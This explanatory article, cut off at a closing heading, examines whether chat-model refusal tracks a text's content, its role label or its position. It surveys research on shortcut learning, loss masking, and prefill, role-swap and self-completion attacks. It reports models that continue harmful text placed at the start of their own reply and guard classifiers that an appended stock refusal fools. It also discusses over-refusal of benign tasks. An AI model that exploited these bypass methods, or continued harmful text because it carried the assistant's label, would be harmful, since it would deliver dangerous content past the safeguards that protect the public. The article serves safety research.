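# Does AI refusal depend on who wrote the harmful text or on what it says?

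## What would it mean for refusal to depend on who wrote the text?

Large language models are programs that predict text. Developers turn one into a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, by training it further on conversations. During this training, they also teach it to decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Researchers call this refusal. In the usual training example, the user's message contains the harmful text and the model's reply opens with a refusal. A model can fit such examples equally well by responding to what the text means, to the fact that a user sent it, or to the fact that a reply is about to begin.

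A model that has learned any of these rules will refuse an ordinary harmful request. The rules lead to different behavior when the harmful text is somewhere else, such as in a document the user has pasted in or in words that appear to be the model's own.

### One string of tokens

A chat appears on screen as separate messages, but the model receives it as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which it continues one token at a time. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for people who run open models, gives an example in which the user writes "Hi there!", the assistant answers "Nice to meet you!", and the user asks "Can I ask a question?" The model receives this exchange as one string. Each message in it is preceded by a marker that opens a turn and the word "user" or "assistant", and followed by a marker that closes the turn. After the user's question, the string ends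 with another opening marker and the word "assistant".

That dangling piece is the assistant header, the tokens that open the assistant's turn. The chat software adds it, and the model's next token becomes the start of the reply. Hugging Face warns that without the header a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, though some models have no header and don't need one.

Each stretch of text has a label, called its role. The usual roles are system (standing instructions from whoever runs the application), user, assistant and tool (material that a program returns, such as a web page). The chat template is the fixed set of markers that shows where each role's text begins and ends. Templates are conventions, and Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they descend from the same base model.

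Roles began as labels that users typed themselves. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, recount that a model of the GPT-3 era, around 2020, might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?" because that was a plausible next line. To get answers, people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into the prompt. With ChatGPT, in 2022, the software began adding the labels, and users could no longer change them.

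A role label therefore indicates who wrote a text, and it can be wrong. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes an assistant message as one that came from the model, but it also lets developers send "assistant" messages that the model never produced. It describes the user role as a catch-all for data that developers want to supply, so a stranger's report pasted into the conversation arrives under the user's label. "Who wrote the text" can thus mean the real author, the author on the label, or the author that the model's internal processing assigns to the text. The model can identify the real author only from clues in its input. The label is one such clue, and there is evidence that writing style can outweigh it.

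### What safety tuning trains

Safety tuning teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It comes after pretraining, the initial training on a large amount of text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical two-stage version from OpenAI. In the supervised stage, the model gets prompts with good answers and learns to reproduce those answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, it writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

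The supervised stage works by lowering a number, the loss, that measures how badly the model predicted the example. Developers normally count only the assistant's tokens towards it. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open instruction-tuned models, has a formula for this that amounts to

$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, and $p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$ is the probability the model assigned to it given the tokens before it. The switch $m_j$ equals 1 inside the assistant's turns and 0 everywhere else. An assistant token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Setting $m_j$ to 0 for user tokens, which is called loss masking, means they add nothing to the loss, however badly the model predicted them.

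Developers mask prompts because a chat model's job is to answer questions rather than guess what the user will ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that training on the prompts can lead a model to memorise them. Masking is conventional but not universal. The trainer documented in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* leaves the prompt out of the loss by default when the data are pairs of prompt and completion, but for whole conversations the developer has to switch on an assistant-only option. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) includes the user's words in the loss but still leaves out the template's markers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt and response tokens separate weights, with the conventional 0 for prompts and 1 for responses as one special case.

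Masking removes direct training on predicting the user's tokens, but the model still uses those tokens to predict every assistant token that follows. In a refusal example, only the refusal's tokens count toward the training loss, and they come straight after the assistant header. Training strengthens the model's reliance on whatever in the preceding text helped predict them. That could be the harmful meaning, the user label, the header, or some mixture, and the example alone does not favour one over another. If the model relies on the label or the header, it has learned a shortcut, which is a rule that fits the training data as well as the intended rule but fails when conditions change.

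### Three hypotheses and a rival

Under the content hypothesis, text with a harmful meaning triggers refusal wherever it appears. Under the speaker hypothesis, harmful text triggers refusal only when the model treats it as coming from the user. Under the position hypothesis, whether the model refuses is determined at the start of the assistant's turn and rarely changes later. The position hypothesis doesn't specify what causes the refusal at that point, so it is compatible with either of the other two.

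Refusal based on who wrote a text can differ from refusal based on what it says when the same passage appears in different places. For example, a passage in which somebody asks for help with a serious crime and sets out part of the plan could be the user's own request or a document the user wants translated into French. It could also appear in an earlier assistant turn, followed by a bland user message inviting the model to continue, or as the opening of the reply the model is now writing.

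| Where the passage sits | Content hypothesis | Speaker hypothesis | Position hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Refuses | Refuses | Can refuse, and does so in its first words |
| User's document, for translation | Refuses | Refuses if the model attributes the document to the user; translates if it attributes the document to someone else | Can refuse, but only at the outset; a translation once begun runs to the end |
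| Earlier assistant turn | Refuses to go on | Goes on | Can refuse, because a new reply is starting |
| Opening of the current reply | Breaks off and refuses | Goes on | Goes on, because the moment for refusing has passed |

The top row is the case that safety tuning normally covers, and it doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart. The bottom row separates content from the other two but cannot separate speaker from position. The earlier assistant turn is a better test of that difference, because the text there carries the assistant's label while the model is still starting a new reply. All of these are tendencies, so a model might refuse nine times in ten in one place and four times in ten in another, and several mechanisms could each contribute.

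Another explanation needs no rule about refusal. A model trained to predict text tends to continue in the manner of what precedes it, whoever wrote it. Given part of a recipe, it tends to write more of the recipe, and given half a sonnet, it tends to write the other half. This tendency can be called continuation pressure. The model that responded to one sum with another showed it in a pure form, and chat training builds on the tendency without removing it. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) treats one kind of safety failure as a contest inside the model between continuing the text and refusing.

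Continuation pressure makes the same prediction as the speaker and position hypotheses for the bottom row of the table, so the most dramatic failures, which are in that row, don't show which explanation is right. A model that continues a harmful opening may be treating the words as its own and therefore safe, it may have passed the point at which it refuses, or it may just be finishing the text. But continuation pressure also makes predictions that the speaker hypothesis gives no reason to expect. If it is the cause, a model should tend to complete unfinished harmful text under the user's label as well as the assistant's, and it should do the same with harmless text. For example, a model whose reply opens with an apology and a refusal should tend to go on refusing, even when the question was innocent.

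### Handling harmful text and producing it

A model that strictly followed the content hypothesis, ignoring the speaker and going by content alone, would be a poor remedy because it would be a bad tool for many people. It would refuse to help a moderator sort abusive posts, a court translator translate a threatening letter, or a historian quote propaganda.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studies detoxification, the task of rewriting hate speech into neutral language, which is needed only because the input is toxic. In its notation, $t(x)$ equals 1 when the input $x$ contains toxic content, $g(x)$ records whether the task is admissible, and $r(y)$ equals 1 when the model's output $y$ is a refusal. A false refusal is a refusal on an admissible input, whatever the value of $t(x)$. An answer that completes the task but also moralizes counts as a partial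 refusal. Under the content hypothesis, refusal depends on $t(x)$, whereas under the intended rule it depends on $g(x)$.

In the October 2025 version of its specification, OpenAI tells its models to comply with limited requests to translate, summarise, classify or otherwise transform text that the user supplies, even when the result would ordinarily be off limits as sensitive or restricted content. Part of the reasoning is that someone who already has a text gains little from a translation of it, and that content moderation depends on such work. However, the model may not add harmful detail, fill in missing parts or correct instructions meant for a crime, and the exception does not override OpenAI's other prohibitions. OpenAI revised the specification in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention this rule.

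So under the intended rule, refusal depends on what the model would help bring about. The model should refuse the criminal request in the top row of the table, translate the document in most cases without adding anything, and decline to extend the plan in the other two places, even though the text there is labeled as the model's own. The speaker still matters as evidence about the task, because the same sentence is an instruction when the user asks for it and text to translate into French when the user provides it as a document.

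People disagree about which tasks count as only handling a text. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) examines how one open model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, responds when sensitive or harmful text appears in five language tasks. It treats sentiment analysis, translation, code-breaking and answering questions from retrieved documents as benign, so it counts refusing them as an error. It doesn't treat rephrasing as benign, because a request to rephrase can itself be a harmful instruction. OpenAI, however, lists paraphrasing among the transformations it allows. Both positions are defensible, since paraphrasing a dangerous text may or may not make it easier to use. But a test that counts every refusal to rephrase as an error will produce different results from one that doesn't.

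Safety tuning can also judge by input or by output. Under the older approach, developers sorted prompts into safe and unsafe and trained the model to comply or refuse accordingly. Yuan and colleagues grade the answer instead. Their reward is the product $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ scores safety, each between 0 and 1, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. For wrongdoing, an answer is judged by whether it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. They compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic with four answers to each. The output-graded model was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Grading the output is a step towards the intended rule, but each training example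 is still a user's prompt followed by the model's answer, so the result doesn't show how such a model treats harmful text that sits anywhere else.

The same work shows that refusal can also depend on what kind of person seems to be asking. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model with the older kind of training, two prompts that asked for the same technical information, one in neutral wording and one in more sinister wording. The model answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the other outright. Both prompts came from the user and sat in the user's turn, so authorship cannot explain the difference.

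Some of that sensitivity is deliberate. OpenAI wants its models to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who just asks, since mentioning a bomb is no reason to refuse, but to refuse the same calculation for someone who says they plan to build one. That distinction depends on the user's apparent intent, whereas the speaker hypothesis is about which participant the model attributes a piece of text to. A model could be good at judging one and bad at judging the other.

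### Prefill, role swap and self-completion

Researchers test the hypotheses by changing where harmful text appears or how much of it is already there. They usually report a refusal rate (the share of harmful test cases in which the model declines) or an attack success rate (the share in which it produces the harmful content). The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse without producing harmful content.

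A prefill is text that the caller supplies as the start of the assistant's reply, which the model then continues. In an everyday example from Hugging Face, the user asks for an answer in JSON, a standard data format, and the caller supplies the first few characters of a record for the model to complete. A prefill test keeps the user's message the same but changes how the reply begins. The supplied words are labeled as the assistant's and also appear where a refusal would normally go, so the speaker hypothesis, the position hypothesis and continuation pressure could each explain a failure on this test.

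In a role swap, the tester moves the same text from one role to another and compares the model's behaviour. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, ran a harmless version of this test on a model they had trained to follow the system's text and treat the user's text as data. A model that tracked roles should have changed its output when they exchanged the contents of the two turns, but their model's output mostly did not change.

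A swap can mislead in two ways. First, turns come in a fixed order, so changing a text's role usually changes its position too. When measuring a model's internal activity, Ye and colleagues deal with this by wrapping the same neutral snippet in each role's markers. The second problem is specific to refusal. A harmful request shows that the user wants the thing done only when it appears in the user's turn, so it may well be reasonable for a model to refuse less often when the same words appear in an assistant turn. A lower refusal rate is evidence of a fault only if the model goes on to produce the harmful content.

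In self-completion, the tester leads the model to finish an incomplete text instead of answering a complete request, so the harmful part does not exist until the model writes it. OpenAI's transformation rule excludes this by forbidding the model to fill in missing parts. Self-completion can be combined with a role swap, because an unfinished text can be placed under either the user's or the assistant's label. If a model completes harmful text about as readily in the user's turn as in its own, continuation pressure is the more likely cause. If it does so only under the assistant's label, with the text in the same place and equally unfinished, the result supports the speaker hypothesis.

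## Why might safety training teach the speaker instead of the meaning?

A model can get almost every safety-tuning example right by following a rule about who is speaking. Once it does, training on those examples does little to teach it a better rule. People who build image classifiers ran into this problem years before anyone trained a chat model.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collected many cases of shortcut learning and argued that they were all instances of the same problem. One example is a classifier that recognizes cows in pastures but fails when the cow is on a beach. Most of the cows in its training photographs were on grass, so it could score well by detecting grass. The usual test would not reveal this, because test photographs normally come from the same collection as the training photographs, so the cows in them are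 mostly on grass too.

They also trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, always placing the stars in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. Location therefore fitted the training pictures as well as shape did, though most people would assume the task was about shape. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes changed corners.

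More data of the same kind doesn't help, since another million photos of cows on grass would repeat the same pattern. When two rules fit the data equally well, the network learns the one that is easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues say that how easy a rule is to learn depends on the network's design, its training data, the loss and the method of adjusting the weights, and that researchers poorly understand how these interact.

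### The empty cell

The text in a chat model's training conversations can be sorted by whether it is harmful and whose turn it is in.

| | User's turn | Assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | Common in safety data; a refusal follows | Almost absent |
| Harmless text | Very common; a helpful reply follows | Very common; the reply carries on |

The top right cell is nearly empty because developers choose assistant turns as examples for the model to imitate, and they don't want it to imitate harmful ones. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) describes one consequence, which it calls refusal position bias. Refusals in safety data consistently come within the first few tokens of the reply, so a model sees hardly any replies that start harmfully and then switch to refusing. Some training data pairs a good reply with a bad one, which may be harmful, but this training makes the bad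 reply less likely without showing the model what to do once a reply already contains harmful text. Companies keep much of their training data private, so the cell may be fuller for some commercial models.

Models can't be learning to refuse everything users write, because most of it is harmless and they would get most of their training examples wrong. That leaves the rule of refusing harmful text (the content hypothesis) and the rule of refusing harmful text only when it comes from the user (the speaker hypothesis). The two rules differ only on harmful text from someone other than the user, and the training data contains no examples of that. The speaker rule is therefore the candidate shortcut.

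### A worked example

A very small model shows what might happen in the empty cell. It gives each text a score $z$ and refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a score of +3 means a 95% chance of refusal and a score of −3 means 5%. The score is

$$z = b + w_h h + w_c c$$

The harm feature $h$ is 1 for harmful text and 0 otherwise. The conjunction feature $c$ equals some size $k$ when the text is harmful and comes from the user, and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights $w_h$ and $w_c$ and the constant $b$.

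Suppose the training data leaves the top right cell empty, and training stops when harmful user text scores +3 and harmless text scores −3. Both features are 0 for harmless text, so $b$ must be −3. The two features must then add 6 together for harmful user text. They always occur together in the data, so any split of the 6 fits equally well.

The training method determines how much each feature adds to the score. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. For each example, it changes each weight by $\eta(y-p)x$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, $y$ is 1 if the model should refuse and 0 if not, $p$ is the model's current probability of refusing, and $x$ is the value of the feature. If $k$ is 1, both weights always change by the same amount, and each feature ends up adding 3. Harmful text in the assistant's turn has the harm feature but not the conjunction feature, so it scores −3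 + 3 = 0, and the model refuses it half the time.

Now suppose $k$ is 2. Each step changes $w_c$ by twice as much as $w_h$, and the score multiplies $w_c$ by 2 again. The conjunction feature therefore has four times the effect of the harm feature, or four fifths of the total. It adds 4.8 and the harm feature adds 1.2. Harmful assistant text gets only the 1.2, so it scores $-3 + 1.2 = -1.8$ and the model refuses it only about 14% of the time. In general, the score for that text is $-3 + 6/(1+k^2)$.

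| Size of the conjunction feature ($k$) | Added by harm | Added by conjunction | Refusal of harmful user text | Refusal of harmful assistant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 95% | 86% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 95% | 14% |

A test that used only users' requests would find no difference between these three models. Longer training doesn't fix the problem. If the model with $k = 2$ trains until its scores reach +6 and −6, the split stays the same, harmful assistant text scores −3.6, and the model's refusal rate on that text falls to about 3%.

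Developers can fix this by filling the empty cell with examples of harmful assistant text. Suppose they train until these examples score +3, as harmful user text does. The conjunction feature is 0 in these examples, so harm alone has to raise the score from −3 to +3, which takes a weight of 6. That weight also brings harmful user text to +3, so the conjunction feature's weight has to be zero.

### What the toy leaves out

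The size $k$ stands in for a feature's availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish availability from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer. They generated artificial data with two features and varied the size of one. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. Networks could rely more on a feature 64 times larger than the other even when it was right only 85% of the time.

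However, they found little of this bias in linear models, and the toy is a linear model. This is probably because their two features sometimes disagreed, which lets a linear model correct for size. In the toy, the features always agree until somebody fills the empty cell.

Adding a few examples to the empty cell, so that speaker and meaning sometimes disagree, may not be enough to teach a model the general rule. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear model one feature that was always right and another, ten times larger, that was right 90% of the time. The other 298 inputs were random noise. The model got all 1,000 training examples right, but scored below 40% on new data in which the larger feature was right only 10% of the time. It had relied on the larger feature where that worked and used the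 noise to fit the exceptions, in effect memorizing them.

The toy model's features are also given in advance, whereas a real network forms its own and can change them during training. The toy model makes one decision per text, whereas a chat model picks one token at a time and is subject to continuation pressure. Refusal is always the correct response to harmful text in the toy model, which is wrong for a translator or a moderator.

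The biggest gap is that we can't determine $k$ for a real chat model from the toy model. It might be small, because detecting "harmful and from the user" requires detecting the harm and also checking the speaker, so harm alone ought to be the easier feature. But when people refuse something in ordinary writing, they are nearly always refusing another person's request, so pretraining may have linked refusal to other people's words before safety tuning began.

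### Experiments with a missing cell

Other researchers have deliberately left one combination of features out of the training data. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained models on tasks where an intended feature always gave the right answer and a shortcut usually appeared with it. They also measured how hard each feature was to extract by counting the bits of information a classifier needed to learn it.

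In one set of tests, the inputs were lists of ten numbers, and the shortcut was whether the list contained a 2. At first, each of the 200,000 training lists had either both the shortcut and the intended feature or neither. The researchers then replaced some with lists that had only the shortcut. When the intended feature was whether the list contained a 1, which is as easy to detect as a 2, replacing 0.1% of the lists (about 200) was enough to eliminate the errors. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took more than a thousand times as many bits to learn, the model still made errors even when a large share of the lists had only the shortcut.

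In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue film reviews. In one task, the model earned reward for positive text if the prompt began with a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text otherwise. The shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating, because the training data never included a high rating without that word. This setup matches each cell in the table of safety data if a high rating stands for harmful text and the word "review" stands for the user label. The missing prompts then correspond to harmful text in the assistant's turn.

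Cruz and colleagues repeated this with other pairs of features. When the training data gave no evidence against the shortcut, models did better on the missing prompts if the intended feature was easier to extract. The researchers then added prompts that had only the shortcut, which correspond to harmless text from users. These taught the models to ignore the shortcut when it appeared alone. Adding them improved results on the missing prompts in the film-rating task, but not for most of the other features. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned the three kinds of training prompt separately, without a rule that extended to the fourth. This is the conjunction shortcut in another setting, and it means that the harmless user text in a chat model's training may do little to improve the model's behavior in the empty cell.

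GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and its tasks were artificial. But both experiments suggest that what happens in the empty cell depends on how easily a model can pick out harm by itself.

### The same gap in safety classifiers

Real safety data also provides an example, though it concerns wording rather than speakers. Many companies run a guard model alongside their chat model to classify conversations as harmful or harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train guards. In one, WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful". In the other, only 114 of 19,750 refusals had a harmful label. The missing combination is a reply that contains both a refusal and harmful content.

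To test that combination, the researchers added a stock refusal to harmful replies, changed nothing else, and counted how often a guard's classification switched from harmful to harmless. They tried three refusals on each reply, with three unrelated sentences as a control. For WildGuard, the guard trained on WildGuardMix, the classification switched on 38% of the harmful replies in one test set for at least one of the refusals, compared with 0.7% for the unrelated sentences. On a second test set, with the refusal at the end of the reply, the figure was 59%. Part of a refusal had less effect than a whole one.

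Two guards trained on a third dataset, Aegis2, changed their verdict in only 5% to 6% of cases, close to their rates for the unrelated sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 safe replies added for variety, such as ones that explain a danger or offer other help, so that a safe reply doesn't always look like a stock refusal. The shortcut theory would predict this result, but these guards also differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the data made the difference.

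Feng and colleagues then looked for the parts of each network that produced the error and switched them off. Across seven guards, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16% to 3%, and the five guards that also label refusals recognized genuine ones almost as well as before. So the guards could recognize a refusal without treating it as proof of safety. They had learned to do both because their training data never required them to do one without the other.

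### The asymmetric safety alignment hypothesis

Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, make the corresponding argument about speakers, which they call "asymmetric safety alignment". They propose that safety tuning trains a model extensively to refuse harmful text from users, but hardly at all to question text labeled as the model's own. The assistant turns in training are good replies by design, so the model learns to treat that label as a sign that the text is safe. It is not trained to check whether it actually wrote the text.

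Duan and Qian's explanation goes further than the conjunction shortcut. A model that has learned to refuse only text that is both harmful and from the user should not refuse harmful text without the user label, so it should refuse a web page under the tool label no more often than an earlier assistant turn. If Duan and Qian are right, the assistant label itself lowers the chance of refusal, so the model should refuse the same text more often under the tool label than under the assistant label.

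Duan and Qian's test did not make that comparison. They report that harmful content labeled as the model's got past the safeguards of a Google image-generating model more often than established attacks from the user's turn did. The paper shows sample images but gives no success rates, and it covers only that model. Duan and Qian also did not inspect any training data, so their explanation of the cause is a conjecture, and continuation pressure could have produced the same result.

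### Does pretraining already supply a concept of harm?

Before safety tuning starts, a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text about crime, danger and cruelty, and it may need only a little tuning to use that knowledge. The argument so far rests on the assumption that the model learns what to refuse during safety tuning.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found good evidence for this. They trained models on replies alone, with the user's turn removed. Some of the replies were refusals that explained what the model would not do and why. When the researchers then gave the models complete conversations, the models refused harmful requests almost as often as models trained on requests and refusals together. The models trained on replies alone can't have learned the connection between a harmful request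 and a refusal from examples that contained no requests, so pretraining must have supplied most of it.

That is a serious problem for the idea that a model starts from nothing and picks up a shortcut from lopsided data. It corresponds to the top row of the toy's results, where harm is the stronger feature and refusal carries over well. But the harmful requests in the test all came in the user's turn, so the experiment fits two explanations. Pretraining could supply a general sense that certain content is harmful, or only the narrower expectation that people turn down bad requests from others. A model with only the narrower expectation would still be likely to continue harmful text under its own label.

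A model can also have a concept without using it. BERT, an older language model that Lovering and colleagues discuss, encodes who did what to whom in a sentence, and researchers can extract this information with over 90% accuracy. Yet after training on a reasoning task, BERT still concluded from "the lawyer followed the judge" that the judge followed the lawyer, because the two sentences contain the same words. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found something similar in small models trained on artificial tasks. Their abilities from pretraining survived further training, which added a thin "wrapper" that used a shortcut in the new data. Removing 5 to 15 neurons began to restore the old ability.

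Safety tuning can do this too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026), two of the three researchers behind the replies-only experiment, tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. In one version, the replies to the harmful requests opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason. In another, they gave only the reason. The researchers then asked both models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon, which the first model declined to explain. The first model answered 39% of the questions, and the second answered 71%.

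Both models answered only about 2% of one standard set of harmful requests, but on a second set the reasons-only model answered 6% and the other model 2%. Both had the same pretraining and therefore the same concept of harm. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock phrase, repeated after many different requests, led the model to rely on alarming words. This shortcut makes a model refuse too much and has nothing to do with who is speaking, but it shows that a few hundred safety examples can steer a model towards a cruder cue than the concept of harm it already had.

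### Whole replies and adversarial conversations

Besides supervised examples, safety tuning includes preference training, which compares whole replies, and reinforcement learning, which grades them. A reply that started badly and then recovered could earn a better grade than one that stayed harmful, which would give the model practice in the case that supervised data leaves out.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) analyzes supervised training and direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. In both, most of the learning signal comes from the first few tokens of the reply. Once a refusal has begun, even the untuned model can predict the rest well, so the model learns little from the later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the effect of position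 in safety training to a learning signal that is concentrated in some places and decays in others.

In reinforcement learning, the model can learn to recover from a harmful opening only if it sometimes writes one. A model that already refuses from the first word will seldom do so, so its training will include few harmful openings unless developers add them deliberately. The GPT-2 experiments also used reinforcement learning, and the preference for easily extracted features persisted.

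Another objection is that safety training is no longer just one harmful request and one refusal, because many developers now train on adversarial conversations, in which somebody works towards a harmful goal over several turns. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a research example, trains the model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. In a token-by-token comparison, the trained model differed from an untrained one throughout the assessment, and most of all near the decision, whereas ordinary safety tuning mostly changes the first few words of the reply. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, so the decision did affect the reply.

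Training of this kind could weaken a shortcut based on position, but its effect on a shortcut based on the speaker depends on what the conversations contain. If the harmful aim appears only in the user's turns and every assistant turn is exemplary, even a very large collection of adversarial conversations will contain no examples of harmful text under the assistant's label followed by a refusal to continue.

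## Why do models carry on with harmful text placed at the start of their own reply?

A prefill test puts harmful text under the assistant's label. Safety data contains almost no harmful text in that position. Many chat models almost never answer a harmful request when they write their own opening, but will continue from a harmful opening that someone else wrote.

The usual explanation comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply, which they called shallow safety alignment. By their definition, a model with deep alignment could start a reply with harmful text and still recover.

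### How much safety is in the first few words

Refusals usually begin with the same few words. When Qi and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI test set, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A small chat model from Google's Gemma family began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

To test how much safety those openings could provide on their own, the researchers supplied a refusal opening for each reply from untuned versions of the two models, which had gone through pretraining but not safety tuning. When no opening was supplied, GPT-4, acting as judge, rated 68.6% of the untuned Llama's replies and 85.4% of the untuned Gemma's as harmful. When replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates were 2.1% and 1.0%. With only "I apologize", both were about 14%, presumably because an apology can lead to something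 other than a refusal. The chat versions' rates were 0% and 2.1% without a supplied opening.

The untuned models had no training in refusing harmful requests, but their pretraining data contained many refusals, and a person who writes "I cannot" rarely goes on to comply. Continuation pressure therefore favors safety when a reply opens with a refusal. Safety tuning could achieve most of its measured effect just by making a few such opening words more likely.

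To find out whether real safety tuning had worked this way, Qi and colleagues compared the tuned and untuned versions of each model token by token. They needed harmful answers for both versions to read, so they had a GPT-3.5 model with disabled safeguards answer all 330 instructions. At each position in an answer, both versions saw the request and the answer so far, and each gave a probability to every token that might come next. The researchers measured the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

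$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{untuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two versions make identical predictions.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the tuned model gives the refusal token a 98% chance and the untuned model gives it 10%, the divergence is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.90), or about 2.16. If they give it 55% and 50%, the divergence is about 0.005.

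For both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later on. A model given a harmful opening would have to recover at these later positions, but the low divergence there means that the tuned model predicts nearly the same next words as a model with no safety tuning.

However, a tuned model can have a low average divergence and still be likely to break off a harmful reply. If it had a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse at every token, the untuned model had a 0.1% chance, and the two otherwise agreed, the divergence at each token would be only about 0.15, compared with 2.16 in the example above. But the tuned model would refuse within 50 tokens about 92% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{50}$). Some of the decline in divergence would also appear after any kind of tuning, since grammar leaves few choices in the middle of a sentence. A prefill test is needed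 to find out whether the model recovers, because the divergence shows only where tuning changed it most.

### Longer openings, fewer refusals

Qi and colleagues ran that test with the same harmful answers. They supplied the first $k$ tokens of each and let the chat models write the rest. As $k$ increased, the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) used much longer openings. Strong chat models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers trained a GPT model to give harmful answers, then gave it the requests from four test sets: AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers cut these answers off at different points, up to 2,500 tokens in, and supplied the first part as the start of another model's reply. The models they tested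 included open ones from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and gpt-oss families, a small DeepSeek model, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They then searched the next 50 tokens of each reply for stock refusal phrases.

On AdvBench, 25 tokens of harmful text cut refusal from about 100% to below 10% for several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens. With 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of the time on AdvBench, 1.3% on HEx-PHI and never on the other two sets. Training on refusals that come partway through a reply slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

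The Gemma figure suggests that the hidden habit described above is very weak, if it exists at all. A 0.4% refusal rate over 50 tokens is about one chance in 12,500 at each token, if the chance is spread evenly. Claude's result is less clear. A 25% rate over 50 tokens is a chance of about 0.6% per token, and if that rate held, the model would refuse nine times in ten within 400 tokens. A 50-token window would miss most of those refusals and count them as failures. However, some replies never recovered, and Zhang and colleagues report that Claude sometimes went on for more than 4,000 tokens.

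Searching for refusal phrases can also overcount successful attacks, because a reply that turns vague, changes the subject or warns about the dangers may contain none of those phrases and still be harmless. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, scored the same kind of test in two ways, supplying the first six tokens of each reply to AdvBench requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the phrase search counted 73.1% of replies as successful attacks, but a model trained as a judge counted only 22.9%. For Vicuna-13B, an older open model, the two methods gave similar results, 90.4% and 91.3%.

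So the drop in refusals that Zhang and colleagues measured may overstate the rise in harmful answers, and by different amounts for different models. The scoring method alone is unlikely to explain the result, because Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 read the replies and also found a steep rise in harm.

Xue and colleagues also compared Vicuna-13B with Wizard-Vicuna-13B, a counterpart without safety tuning, as the supplied openings got longer. Safety tuning gave no protection, as expected from the low KL divergence at later positions.

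### The same passage before and after the assistant header

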